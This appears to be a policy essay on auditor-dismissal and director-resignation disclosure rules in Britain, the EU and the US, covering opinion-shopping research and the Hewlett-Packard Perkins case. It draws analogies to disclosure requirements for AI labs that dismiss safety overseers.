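In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires an auditor who leaves a listed company, bank or insurer to send the company a statement of the reasons, whatever the circumstances. The company then has 14 days to circulate the statement or ask a court to block it, unless the auditor states that nothing in it needs to come to the attention of shareholders or creditors. The court can block the statement if the auditor is using it to seek "needless publicity for defamatory matter". A US auditor, by contrast, only comments on an account that the company has written. The British approach probably works better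 for resignations than for dismissals, since a dismissed auditor may not know the company's reasons.

British auditors can also respond before they lose the job. Shareholders may dismiss an auditor by majority vote at any time, but whoever proposes the vote must give 28 days' notice. The auditor can ask the company to circulate a written response and can speak at the meeting. A US auditor's response letter usually appears after the decision, so it can inform investors but is unlikely to reverse it.

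The European Union goes further by restricting dismissals. Article 38 of its 2006 directive on statutory audits allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a difference of opinion over accounting treatments or audit procedures. If an auditor leaves before the end of its term, both the company and the auditor must inform the national audit regulator and adequately explain why. In Britain, which kept a related protection after leaving the EU, shareholders can go to court if a company removes its auditor over such a difference of opinion.

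The European rule protects auditors more directly than disclosure does, but enforcing it requires establishing why the company dismissed its auditor. A company that dislikes its auditor's opinions may also have a genuine complaint about fees or service. It can also avoid the rule by waiting until the auditor's term ends and appointing another firm, because Article 38 restricts dismissals but does not guarantee reappointment.

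## Whether companies shop for opinions and whether disclosure stops them

The SEC adopted most of the current auditor-change rule in 1988, and researchers have since used the filings it requires to study opinion shopping. They have fairly good evidence that some US companies still change auditors to avoid an unwelcome opinion. They know much less about how many more would do so without the rule.

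### Comparing opinions before and after a switch

Several early American studies ran the obvious test, checking whether companies got better opinions after changing auditors, and found no improvement. *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024) describes one from 1982, in which Chow and Rice found that among companies that had received a qualified opinion, those that switched auditors were no less likely to receive another qualified opinion than those that kept theirs. Some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

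But a company that shops for an opinion is trying to avoid the one its current auditor would issue this year, which may be quite different from last year's. Suppose a company received a clean opinion last year but has since run short of cash. Its auditor now plans to issue a going-concern opinion, which warns that the company may not survive the coming year. The company hires a more lenient firm and receives another clean opinion. The shopping worked, but comparing the opinions before and after the switch would show no change. Such a comparison also leaves out companies that considered switching, found no auditor more lenient than their own, and stayed.

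Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, proposed a different test and applied it to British companies. It uses two probabilities for the same company in the same year:

- P(old) is the chance of a modified opinion if the company keeps its auditor.
- P(new) is the chance of a modified opinion if it hires a new one.

A company shops successfully if it dismisses its auditor when P(old) is greater than P(new), and keeps its auditor otherwise. A company receives only one opinion a year, so nobody can observe both probabilities, and a statistical model has to estimate them.

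### American dismissals from 1996 to 1998

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the test to the United States. The data covered 19,273 annual audits, 828 of them after the company had dismissed its previous auditor. Lennox excluded resignations because an auditor's decision to leave is not evidence that the company was shopping for an opinion. About 7% of the audits ended in a modified opinion, usually a going-concern warning.

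The first step was to model how auditors reach their opinions, using the company's previous audit opinion, its finances, and whether it had just changed auditors. New auditors were more lenient than old ones towards companies whose last opinion was modified, and slightly stricter towards companies whose last opinion was clean. The second step was to check whether companies took advantage of this difference, and they did. The association was far too strong to be chance.

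Lennox classed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, as opinion shopping. In these cases, switching auditors cut the predicted chance of a modified opinion by 18 percentage points on average. In the other 686, it raised the chance by about 2 points. The average reduction across all the dismissals was less than 2 points, which helps explain why earlier researchers saw no improvement.

The 17% figure is cruder than it looks because, in the model Lennox used for the predictions, only the company's last opinion determines whether a new auditor looks more lenient than the old one. On the model's internal scale, a change of auditor adds 0.17 to the risk of a modified opinion if the last opinion was clean, and subtracts 0.68 if it was modified. The company's profits, debts and size affect how much the probability differs, but not the direction. The 142 "shopping" dismissals must therefore be those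 that followed a modified opinion.

Some of those companies were probably shopping for opinions, but the test also counts others that may have been short of money and wanted a cheaper auditor. It would miss the company in the earlier example, which changed auditors just before its first warning. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of how many dismissals had an obvious motive for shopping. Item 304 already requires companies to disclose modified opinions from the past two years, so a reader of the filings could pick out most of the same dismissals without a model.

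The timing of the dismissals, which the model does not use, gives some separate support for Lennox's interpretation. The median shopping dismissal came 28 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 85 days for the others. A company shopping for an opinion might dismiss its auditor late because it waits until it is fairly sure what the auditor will write, wants to leave the new auditor little time to find problems, or needs longer to find a compliant firm. However, struggling companies may also make decisions late for reasons unrelated to the audit.

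Only 163 of the 828 companies gave a reason for the dismissal, most often that they wanted lower fees. Lennox found no correlation between opinion shopping and whether a company gave a reason, so a reader could not have treated a missing explanation as a warning sign.

### What a committee's approval tells a reader

Companies did disclose in their filings whether the audit committee had approved or recommended the dismissal, so it is possible to work out how much a reader could learn from that one fact. The table covers the 684 dismissals at companies that had an audit committee.

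| Audit committee | Classed as shopping | Other dismissals | Total | Share classed as shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 37 | 379 | 416 | 9% |
| Did not approve | 61 | 207 | 268 | 23% |
| All | 98 | 586 | 684 | 14% |

A reader who doesn't know the committee's decision can estimate the chance of opinion shopping at 98 in 684, or 14%. That estimate rises to 61 in 268, or 23%, if the filing reports no approval, and falls to 37 in 416, or 9%, if it reports approval.

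Calculating with odds gives the same result. Approval was missing in 62% of the shopping dismissals and 35% of the others, so a missing approval is about 1.8 times as likely when the company is shopping. This raises the odds of shopping from roughly 1:6 to roughly 1:3.4.

The disclosure is therefore informative, but more than three out of four unapproved dismissals did not involve opinion shopping. A similar disclosure by an AI lab, such as whether the board had approved a safety lead's dismissal, might also justify asking questions without proving a bad motive.

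A filing that reports no committee approval is also ambiguous, because the committee may have objected to the dismissal or never considered it. In many cases the full board approved the dismissal instead. Lennox tried to separate these possibilities by counting committee meetings. Committees met more often in years when the company dismissed its auditor, even when the filing did not report their approval, and they met no less often when the dismissal looked like opinion shopping. Lennox concluded that committees were objecting to these dismissals rather than staying out of them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because no filing recorded a committee vote against a dismissal.

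The objections may have led some audit committee members to leave. About a quarter of members left in the year of the dismissal. Independent members were significantly more likely to leave where the model predicted that the committee had disapproved, but members with ties to management were not. Opinion shopping had no significant association with departures among directors outside the committee.

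The filings did not show whether the independent members resigned in protest or management pushed them out. Both kinds of departure would matter at an AI lab. If two directors resigned after objecting to the dismissal of a lab's head of safety, a rule limited to forced departures would require the lab to disclose only the dismissal.

Lennox could study only dismissals that went ahead, because a company that keeps its auditor does not have to report that its managers wanted a new one. The audit committees in the study had therefore all failed to stop a dismissal, so the study can't show whether audit committees are generally powerless.

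The approval item has probably become less useful since then. Sarbanes-Oxley made audit committees responsible for choosing auditors, so a listed company can hardly change its auditor without the committee's involvement. If nearly every filing reports approval, readers can no longer use it to tell suspicious dismissals from ordinary ones.

### Shopping after Sarbanes-Oxley

Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014) found in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* that opinion shopping continued after that reform. They applied a version of Lennox's test to 30,333 annual observations of US companies between 2004 and 2012. Of 2,524 changes of auditor, they classed 1,004, or 40%, as shopping.

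These figures don't show that shopping more than doubled after the reform, because Choi and colleagues used a different model, looked only at going-concern opinions, and included auditor resignations in their main sample. They also counted a change as shopping if it reduced the predicted chance of a warning even slightly. Only 83 of the 1,004 companies (8%) went from a going-concern opinion to one without a warning, though that is still much higher than the 1% among the other companies that switched auditors.

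More usefully, Choi and colleagues examined discretionary accruals in the accounts that followed. These are accounting adjustments to profit that a company's ordinary business does not seem to explain. After allowing for other differences, they averaged 8.9% of assets at the companies classed as shopping and 4.0% at others that had changed auditors. The shopping companies were also more likely to restate their accounts later, and they paid their new auditors about 6% more. Choi and colleagues concluded that these companies were finding auditors who were more willing to give way.

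Discretionary accruals are a noisy measure, and a new auditor might reasonably charge a risky client more. The later restatements are stronger evidence because the companies themselves had to correct their accounts.

DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, avoided some of these problems by studying accounting estimates. Companies have to estimate things such as how long their equipment will last, and a more generous estimate can raise reported profit. When a company changes an estimate, it must disclose the exact effect, so researchers don't have to infer it.

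DeFond and colleagues collected 1,809 changes of auditor between 2004 and 2015 and compared the three years before each with the three years after. Discretionary changes in accounting estimates that increased profit appeared in 2.0% of company-years before a switch and about 4.5% afterwards. They found no significant increase in changes that gave managers no such advantage or were outside managers' control. Companies that made the profit-increasing changes after switching were more likely to restate their profits downward later, and their shares did worse.

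This is probably the best evidence that some companies find auditors who let them report what they want. But the new auditors may not have known what was happening. As DeFond and colleagues point out, a new auditor knows the company less well, so managers may have fooled it. A newly hired safety lead could be at the same disadvantage, especially if the lab had dismissed the people who understood its earlier tests.

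Desai and colleagues also found successful opinion shopping among financially distressed US companies that had received going-concern opinions. It was more common among companies that switched to an auditor outside the four largest firms. Smaller audit firms generally have less to lose from lawsuits, though they may also be the only ones willing to take on such clients.

Companies can also shop for opinions without changing audit firms. China makes public the names of the partners in charge of audits, and *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) found that companies there influenced which partner their audit firm assigned to them. They were more likely to succeed if they were economically important to the firm. Companies that did this had lower-quality earnings. Where opinions improved, the new partners had a record of issuing clean opinions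 more often than the partners they replaced.

Item 304 would not require a US company to report such a change, because the audit firm stays the same. An AI lab could similarly keep its safety team but give a particular assessment to a more agreeable member. A rule limited to dismissals and dissolved teams would not cover this.

### When a switch is harmless

A company that avoids a going-concern warning by changing auditors may not have deserved the warning. Auditors can fail to warn about a company that then collapses, but they can also mistakenly warn about one that is sound. A sound company facing such a warning has a good reason to look for another auditor.

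*Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement* (Dye, 1991) models this possibility. In one version of the model, the company knows more about its finances than the auditor does, but its published reports reflect only what the auditor knows. The company is more likely to replace the auditor if its own information is good and the auditor's is bad. A dismissal after an unfavourable opinion could therefore be good news about the company.

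*Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2019) describes a real case that fits this theory fairly well. Chen, Francis and Hou studied US companies that kept their audit firm but switched to another of its offices. These companies did avoid going-concern opinions, but those at low risk of bankruptcy succeeded more often. They tended to choose offices that issued few unwarranted warnings, and their later earnings were of higher quality than those of companies whose switches failed. Chen, Francis and Hou concluded that the switches mostly improved audit quality.

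Companies may also dismiss auditors for doing a bad job. *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements* reports that companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors after severe restatements, mainly when the auditor was not one of the four largest firms. A severe restatement means the auditor missed something important, so replacing the auditor could strengthen oversight.

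Safety overseers can also make both kinds of mistake. A safety lead who repeatedly predicts serious harm from models that turn out to be safe may be a poor judge of risk, and a lab could reasonably want someone better. When a company dismisses its auditor, its later accounts give researchers some way to tell whether the dismissal was justified or evasive. This is harder to tell at an AI lab, because a lab that releases a model without incident may have been right about the risk or may have been lucky.

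### How disclosure could deter

The basic argument for deterrence is that disclosure makes a suspicious dismissal more expensive. In simplified form, a company gains by switching auditors only if

p × G > C + q × D

where p is the reduction in the chance of a modified opinion, G is what avoiding that opinion is worth, and C is the ordinary cost of changing auditors. On the other side, q is the chance that the filing reveals the company's motive or its dispute with the auditor, and D is the loss the company suffers if it does.

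Suppose switching auditors cuts the chance of a warning by 18 percentage points, the average Lennox estimated for shopping dismissals. The other figures are invented. If avoiding the warning is worth $10 million, the expected gain is $1.8 million. With ordinary switching costs of $500,000, disclosure has to add at least $1.3 million in expected losses to deter the company. If being found out would cost $5 million, the filing has to reveal the problem at least 26% of the time. A rule that companies can easily evade will therefore deter little, even if exposure is very costly. Strict enforcement will also deter little if nobody reacts to the filings.

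Disclosure could also affect auditors who keep their jobs. An established auditor usually earns more from a client than it costs to serve that client, partly because it has already paid to learn the business. Choi and colleagues, drawing on DeAngelo's 1981 work and on Dye's, note that an auditor has a reason to compromise because it would lose this extra income if dismissed. If disclosure makes dismissal harder for the company, the threat becomes less credible and the auditor can more safely refuse.

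However, if disclosure makes companies reluctant to change auditors, each client becomes a more secure source of income, so the auditor has more to lose if a company would still carry out its threat to switch. In theory, then, disclosure might not make auditors more independent, although the lower risk of dismissal seems likely to outweigh the larger loss. Safety employees with valuable unvested shares face a similar pressure, because dismissal could cost them much more than their salary.

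Dye's model suggests another reason for optimism about disclosure. In the version where the company and its auditor have the same information and can communicate it through the accounts, the company generally keeps its auditor, because hiring another would not hide what outsiders already know. Item 304 is meant to bring companies a little closer to that situation by putting the old auditor's concerns on record. Actual filings fall well short of it because they describe only some concerns, often briefly.

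### How investors react

For most public companies, the main penalty for a worrying disclosure is a fall in the share price. *A market test of investor reaction to disagreements* (Smith and Nichols, 1982) found a significant negative investor reaction when companies disclosed disagreements with their former auditors. This supports the theory, because managers who own shares or options lose money when the price falls.

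Other results are less clear. Fried et al. studied the requirements the SEC adopted in 1978 by comparing companies that changed auditors with similar companies that did not. Share prices seemed to fall around auditor changes in general, for reasons that were hard to interpret, but the results did not support the requirement to describe disagreements.

Investors seem to distinguish between types of bad news. *The Effects of Firm Size, Corporate Governance Quality, and Bad News* (Ettredge, Johnstone and colleagues, 2011) reviews several studies, which found that share prices fell when auditors resigned and when companies disclosed events that cast doubt on the reliability of their accounts, but not when the disclosed problem concerned only internal controls.

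One of the clearest market reactions occurs when a company reports an auditor's departure without naming a successor, as it must if it has not yet found one. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) describes research by Lynch, who found that shares fell by an average of 2.3% after such filings. The fall was 2.9% after a resignation and 1.1% after a dismissal. There was no significant reaction when one filing reported both the departure and the new auditor.

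Investors may reasonably suspect that a company that has no replacement ready did not plan the change. A rule for AI labs could easily provide the same information by requiring a lab to say whether it has appointed a successor and, if so, when that person starts.

These falls are small compared with the drop of about a third in Super Micro's share price when it reported its auditor's resignation in 2024. A company facing a going-concern warning might well accept a 1% fall to avoid the warning. The deterrent therefore depends heavily on managers fearing that their filing will be one of the unusual ones that contain something alarming.

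Shareholder pressure may also be weaker at an AI lab. Investors rely on audited accounts to value a company, so they have good reason to object when it drops a strict auditor. If a lab dismissed a safety lead who was delaying a profitable product, some investors would worry about lawsuits, regulation or a disaster, but others might welcome the dismissal, and the share price could rise. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the company's largest investor openly sided with him. A disclosure rule for labs would probably have to rely more on regulators, customers, employees and courts than on shareholders.

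### Late and incomplete filings

The deterrent also depends on how likely a company is to report its problem. The SEC had trouble with this from the beginning. Before it changed the rule in 1974, companies had to report only when they hired a new auditor, not when they lost the old one, so a company that had fallen out with its auditor could delay the news by delaying the appointment.

Smith (1988) studied this rule change in *An Investigation of Securities-and-Exchange-Commission Regulation of Auditor Change Disclosures*. According to *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk*, Smith noted that many of the auditor changes companies had been slow to report were involuntary on their part. The reporting deadline now runs from the departure itself, so a company can no longer hide a dispute by leaving the post empty. The choice of which event triggers disclosure can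 therefore matter a good deal, but this evidence concerns when bad news comes out and does not show whether fewer companies shopped for opinions.

The SEC still receives incomplete filings. Its staff review some filings and write to companies about anything missing. Ettredge and colleagues examined the letters published between May 2005 and April 2007, when 418 companies received comments on their auditor-change reports. After excluding minor problems and companies without enough data, they were left with 161 companies that had omitted required information. Of these, 64 had omitted bad news, such as a resignation, a disagreement or an earlier going-concern opinion.

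The researchers matched each of the 64 with a company that had the same kind of bad news but disclosed it. The companies that complied generally had stronger governance, with more frequent board meetings and more active audit committees. Once the researchers allowed for governance, size made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the view that companies omit information because they are too small to understand the rules.

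A second comparison was between all 161 companies and a new set that had filed complete reports. Companies with bad news were less likely to comply, especially if their board had not approved the change or their auditor had recently issued a going-concern opinion. Innocent mistakes should not have been more common among companies with bad news, so Ettredge and colleagues suspected that some managers were deliberately leaving the news out.

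Their method could detect only some violations. The SEC's staff can see that a filing fails to say whether the auditor resigned, but they cannot tell that a statement denying any disagreement is false unless the auditor contradicts it. Companies did usually correct their filings after receiving a letter, so a regulator that reads the reports can get simple omissions fixed with fairly little effort.

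An AI regulator could do the same for a lab's report, provided the rule specified what the report must contain. False denials would be harder to catch, particularly if the dismissed overseer feared a lawsuit or still held shares in the lab. A weakly governed lab might also be the most likely to dismiss an overseer for bad reasons and the least likely to report it properly.

### What the disclosures predict

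If companies followed the rule fully, a disclosed disagreement should be a useful warning of accounting trouble. Jeffrey Burks of the University of Notre Dame and Jennifer Sustersic Stevens of Ohio University tested this on about 1,400 auditor dismissals. They found that companies that disclosed disagreements or other concerns were no more likely to later restate their accounts than companies that disclosed none (summarised in Roddel, 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*).

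The date of the dismissal was more informative. Companies usually hire an auditor early in the financial year, so a dismissal in the second half suggests that something changed their minds. Burks and Stevens found that dismissals after the second quarter raised the chance of a later restatement by roughly 40%. If 10 in 100 companies would otherwise have restated, about 14 would do so after a late dismissal. This is a useful signal, but most companies that dismissed their auditors late would still not restate.

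The study's abstract, reproduced in Marsh's *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*, adds that later dismissals also predicted delistings and material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's financial controls. These patterns largely remained after Burks and Stevens accounted for what the companies had disclosed. Their analysis pointed to undisclosed conflicts with the old auditor as the explanation, rather than the new auditor having too little time. Yet companies that dismissed their auditors late were no more likely to report disputes.

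*Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* supports the general point with a different definition. It treats an auditor change as planned if it came between the audit report and the shareholders' meeting, and as abrupt otherwise. Between 2003 and 2014, abrupt changes were more strongly related to signs of risk at the company than planned ones.

Burks argued that companies disclose auditors' concerns so rarely and inconsistently that the disclosures have no predictive power. That seems the most likely explanation, but disclosure may also help prevent the trouble it would otherwise predict. A company that publicly reports a dispute may attract closer attention from its new auditor and the SEC, which would make it harder to misstate its accounts afterwards.

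DeFond and colleagues also found that companies reporting disagreements with their old auditors were more likely to make discretionary, profit-increasing changes to their estimates after the switch, which is a reason not to dismiss the disclosures altogether. They studied a narrower kind of behaviour than restatements in general, so the two results can both be right. A disclosed disagreement may be evidence of the kind of accounting a company wants without predicting whether anyone will later force it to correct its accounts.

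Letting the auditor write the explanation has not clearly worked better. A 1999 study of British companies by Dunn and colleagues, quoted in *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk*, found that "very few auditors" who resigned reported problems that shareholders or creditors should know about. Some may have had nothing to report, but an auditor who wants other clients and could be sued has good reasons to be discreet.

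Burks and Stevens proposed that regulators ask companies directly why they had dismissed their auditors. The SEC asked Blue Wave Group this in 2010 and received an unusually frank reply. The company said that its auditor had misled it about its expertise and lacked "the work ethic that the company felt was needed", and that its main contact there was still a student. It had kept the auditor longer than it wanted because its annual report was due. One example cannot show that most companies would answer so fully, and this answer gave only the company's side. But it is harder to answer a specific question with standard wording than to fill in a general form that way.

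These results support having AI labs report facts they cannot easily soften, such as the date of a dismissal, rather than asking them to characterise a dispute. Readers can compare the date of an auditor change with the company's financial year, but labs have no equivalent calendar. A dismissal date would therefore be useful only if readers also knew when the lab completed its safety tests and when it decided to release the model. A safety lead's dismissal between those two dates would deserve more attention than one several months after a release.

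### What would happen without the rule

The auditor-change rule does not appear to have stopped opinion shopping, but it may have reduced it. Lennox found 142 suspicious dismissals, but all the companies were subject to the rule, so the count does not show whether there would have been more without it. The filings also do not show how many companies considered dismissing their auditors and decided against it.

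Lennox's data fit a rule that prevented half of all shopping dismissals just as well as a rule that had no effect. Suppose the rule had prevented that half and no other dismissals. Without it there would have been 284 shopping dismissals instead of 142, and the same 686 ordinary ones, so shopping would have accounted for 29% of the total instead of 17%.

Lennox expected shopping to be less common in the United States than in Britain, because US companies had to disclose disagreements with their auditors, while British companies did not even have to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors. The test found successful shopping in both countries. This is evidence that the US rule did not eliminate shopping, but it doesn't show whether American companies did it less. The two countries also differed in their courts, audit markets and company law, so even a reliable difference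 in rates would be hard to attribute to disclosure.

Comparing outcomes before and after each rule change has similar problems. The SEC strengthened the rule in 1988, when competition between audit firms was already increasing. Sarbanes-Oxley later changed who hires auditors, who regulates them and what penalties they face, all within a short time. Researchers could learn more by comparing two groups of companies if a regulator applied a new requirement to one group first. Even that would be difficult with so few AI labs, since Lennox found only 142 suspicious dismissals in more than 19,000 audits.

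If a disclosure rule made it embarrassing to dismiss an overseer, a company might keep the overseer and apply pressure in private, as some companies may do with their auditors. A fall in dismissals would therefore not show that disclosure had stopped companies from shopping for opinions either. At an AI lab, fewer reported removals could mean that managers had started listening to their safety staff, or that the staff had stopped objecting.

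## Directors who leave over a disagreement

Form 8-K also has a rule for directors who leave over a disagreement with their company. At a listed AI lab, it would apply to the safety overseers who are directors. Companies almost never give disagreement as the reason a director left, even though unexpected departures are often a sign of trouble.

### What the company must report

Item 5.02 of the SEC's *Form 8-K* requires a company to report when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement about the company's "operations, policies or practices". At least one executive officer must know about the disagreement. The company must give the date, list the board committees the director sat on, and briefly describe the disagreement that it believes caused the departure, in whole or in part. The same duty applies when a director is removed for cause, which usually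 means for misconduct or neglect of duty.

The company must give the director a copy of its account no later than the day it files, and the chance to reply with a letter saying whether the account is correct. It must file any such letter within two business days of receiving it. It must also file anything the director has already written to it about the circumstances of the departure, so a director who resigns with a detailed letter can put those details on the public record.

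Other departures require much less.

| Departure | What the company must file | Published reply |
|---|---|---|
| Director resigns or refuses to stand again over a disagreement | Date, committee seats, description of the disagreement | Yes |
| Removal of a director for cause | Date, committee seats, description of any disagreement behind it | Yes |
| Removal of a director without cause | Fact and date | No |
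| Director leaves for any other reason | Fact and date | No |
| Chief executive or another specified top executive leaves for any reason | Fact and date | No |
| Anyone else leaves | Nothing | No |

Under Item 5.02, a company has to disclose less when shareholders remove a troublesome director without cause than when a director resigns in protest. The auditor-change rule has no such gap. Unlike that rule, Item 5.02 also depends on why the director left, so a company that wants to avoid disclosure can argue that the disagreement was not the reason, or that the director had no disagreement with the company at all.

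### The Hewlett-Packard case

The computer maker Hewlett-Packard made the second argument in 2006. That January it had begun investigating who was leaking confidential board discussions to the press. Thomas Perkins, a venture capitalist, chaired the board's governance committee. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), he believed that he and the board's chair, Patricia Dunn, had agreed to deal with the leaker privately and tell the other directors only that the matter was settled. Dunn denied agreeing to this. In April the investigators tentatively identified George Keyworth, a long-serving director, as the leaker, and Dunn decided to take their findings to the full board.

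The board met on 18 May. Perkins repeatedly objected that Dunn should have approached Keyworth privately, and he questioned whether a fairly minor offence justified asking a valuable director to resign. The board still voted by secret ballot to ask Keyworth to go. Perkins restated his objections, which the minutes recorded, then resigned and walked out. Keyworth refused to resign.

On 22 May HP reported that Perkins had resigned, without mentioning a disagreement. Its outside lawyer, Larry Sonsini, had first phoned Perkins to ask whether his dispute was with the company. Perkins replied that it was "between me and Pattie" and asked HP to say only that he had resigned, according to a New Yorker account quoted in *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe* (Parloff, 2007).

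After Perkins asked how the investigators had worked, HP told him in June that they had used "pretexting", which meant obtaining phone records by pretending to be someone else. Perkins and the SEC's staff both later questioned the May filing. On 6 September HP gave a fuller account in its *Form 8-K* (2006), but maintained that the May filing had been accurate and complete. It said Perkins had expressed "personal frustration" with Dunn and had confirmed at the time that he had no disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices.

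The SEC rejected this argument in May 2007. It found that Perkins had resigned over the decisions to present the findings to the full board and to ask Keyworth to resign. Both decisions concerned corporate governance and HP's policies on sensitive information, so his disagreement was with the company. HP had acted on legal advice, but the SEC did not need to prove any intent to mislead. An SEC official said in a press release, "The company viewed this as a personal dispute" (SEC, 2007).

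The SEC's reading is more convincing than HP's, though HP's had some basis because Perkins himself had called the dispute personal. A chair's choice of what to put before the board is part of how a company is governed, and the board itself decided to make the request to Keyworth. The case also suggests that a director cannot release the company from its duty to disclose by asking it to be discreet. The case matters for AI labs because disputes over safety are usually also disputes between particular people, and a lab could easily describe one as a clash of personalities or a loss of trust.

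The sanction was mild. HP agreed to an order not to violate the rule again, paid no fine and did not admit the findings.

The SEC's order does not mention Perkins's later claim that the investigators' methods had contributed to his resignation. Parloff notes that other directors said the methods had not come up at the meeting. A proper filing in May would therefore have described a quarrel over procedure and would probably not have revealed the pretexting, but it might have prompted someone to ask about the investigation more than three months before HP disclosed it.

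### How often companies report a disagreement

*The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) covers 54,404 Form 8-K reports filed between 2016 and 2024 by large US companies in the S&P 500 index. Of these, 3,825 reported the resignation of a director or senior executive, and only four of those 3,825 (0.1%) disclosed a disagreement.

Earlier studies found higher rates. Bar-Hava and colleagues found that disagreements accounted for 1.6% of the resignations they collected for 2004 to 2012. Marshall found 278 departures over disagreements between 1994 and 2006, which Eckstein and Granov estimate was around 5% of all resignations. That estimate is too high because it divides thirteen years of these departures by six years of resignations.

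The 0.1% figure, however, probably understates how often directors' disputes become public, because it includes senior executives, whose disagreements companies don't have to report. It also covers only large, successful companies, and open disputes may be more common at small ones. Agrawal and Chen, for example, studied 181 disputed resignations at just 80 small companies.

The four filings covered twelve directors:

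- Six directors of the pipeline company Williams resigned together in 2016 after failing to oust its chief executive. The Wall Street Journal had the story a day before the filing.
- Four directors left Bio-Rad, which makes laboratory equipment, in 2017. The company cited disagreements over "executive personnel and corporate governance matters" and gave no details.
- Dominique Mielle left the Californian utility PG&E in 2020. She objected to how it was carrying out the governor's plan for the company, which included replacing the board and improving safety.
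- Steven Shulman left the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2022. He wrote that its refusal to class him as an independent director had kept him out of several board meetings.

Eckstein and Granov observe that the public often already knew about the dispute, so the filings added less than one might expect.

The number of unreported disagreements is hard to estimate. Eckstein and Granov argue that directors would rarely give up well-paid and desirable seats without a disagreement. But the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer says directors usually leave because they reach a mandatory retirement age or a tenure limit.

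Cases where later reporting differed from the filing are somewhat better evidence. Meta announced in 2022 that Peter Thiel would not stand for re-election. News reports later said that he had criticised the company's focus on the metaverse, its virtual-reality project, at a board meeting before he left. But reports at the time of the announcement said he wanted to concentrate on electing political candidates, so the disagreement may not have been why he left.

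Tesla's chief accounting officer, Dave Morton, resigned in 2018 after less than a month in the job. He had reportedly concluded that Elon Musk and other executives were ignoring his concerns about taking the company private. Tesla's filing reported no disagreement with him. Item 5.02 would not have required Tesla to report one, since it doesn't require companies to explain why an officer left.

### What unexplained departures predict

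A director's departure can be informative even when no reason is given. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) identified departures by comparing successive annual shareholder documents, without considering companies' explanations. The final sample covered 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 companies between 1999 and 2010, according to the CFA Institute (2017).

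They then estimated how likely each director was to stay another year, using facts such as age, attendance and other commitments. Their fuller model also included the company's performance. They called a departure a surprise if they had estimated a more than 75% chance that the director would stay.

In the twelve months after a director's surprise departure, companies were more likely to restate their accounts, face a lawsuit for securities fraud or make an acquisition that investors disliked. Expected departures did not show this pattern. Share prices also fell when companies announced surprise departures, which suggests that investors could partly distinguish the two kinds.

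When a company runs into trouble after a good director leaves, the loss may have weakened the board and caused the trouble, or the director may have seen it coming and left. To separate these explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at directors who died in office, since these deaths are unexpected and unrelated to the company's prospects. They found no significant increase in trouble after the deaths and concluded that directors were mostly leaving ahead of bad news. Deaths in office are rare, so the test could have missed a modest effect on the quality of the board.

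This result is discouraging for anyone relying on independent directors, because those with a reputation to protect may leave just when the company most needs them. It also suggests that a director's sudden departure from an AI lab deserves attention even if the lab gives no reason. But the pattern appears across thousands of companies, and a single resignation from a board of seven could easily have an innocent explanation.

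The wording of the explanation may help show whether a company is in trouble. *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, by Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, found that companies tended to be performing poorly, and to continue performing poorly, when the stated reason for a resignation was vague, impossible to check or missing. In Lennox's study of auditor dismissals, giving no reason was not a warning sign, perhaps because it is so common in those cases.

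Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the boardroom*, studied 52 cases in which directors publicly announced their resignations. About half said they were too busy, and the rest criticised the company. The critics were finance professionals who had served on audit and pay committees, and they tended to leave companies with weak boards and signs of inflated earnings. Their criticism appeared to push boards into management changes that were associated with better share performance. The sample is small, though, and some of these companies might have changed their managers anyway.

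### Why directors stay silent

The most obvious risk of speaking out is to a director's career. Marshall found that directors who resigned in protest suffered a net loss of 85% of their board seats over the next five years, according to Eckstein and Granov. Protest may not explain all of that loss, because directors of companies that restate their accounts or get into financial distress also tend to lose seats. But in a study of directors' votes in China, Jiang, Wan and Zhao found that those who dissented and stayed on the board eventually gained opportunities elsewhere. Other companies may value directors who think independently but avoid those who might embarrass them when they leave.

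Directors who resign may also fear lawsuits. In 2013 a Delaware court refused to dismiss a claim that three independent directors of Puda Coal had breached their duties. They had resigned after learning that the company's chairman had allegedly taken most of its assets, and their departure left him as the only director. The court also let similar claims proceed against former directors of the jewellery company Fuqi, some of whom had resigned in protest at a mishandled investigation. Neither ruling decided whether the directors were liable.

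Eckstein and Granov argue that these rulings discourage resignations in protest. That is probably true, but the rulings don't explain very well why directors who resign do so quietly. The judge in Puda Coal objected to the directors leaving the company under the control of a man they distrusted, and a quiet resignation would have had the same result. The better legal reason for silence is that a public protest may attract a lawsuit.

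Directors may also leave quietly for financial or personal reasons. Shares and options made up about 63% of directors' pay in a 2023 survey of 600 mid-sized public companies, so a director who alarms investors may lose money. Anthropic's trustees, who own no shares in the company, should feel less of this pressure. Many directors have also worked together for years and may not want to bring lawsuits or bad publicity on their colleagues.

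Companies have similar reasons to say little, and they write the first account. Eckstein and Granov found few cases in which the SEC had enforced Item 5.02, and HP's punishment was hardly a deterrent. They propose that companies state explicitly whether a disagreement led to the departure. The departing director would also have to sign the company's account or file their own, with penalties for leaving out anything important. Signing would make it riskier for a director to go along with a misleading account, but Eckstein and Granov acknowledge that a director who had signed one would have more reason never to correct it.

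### Safety overseers the rule would miss

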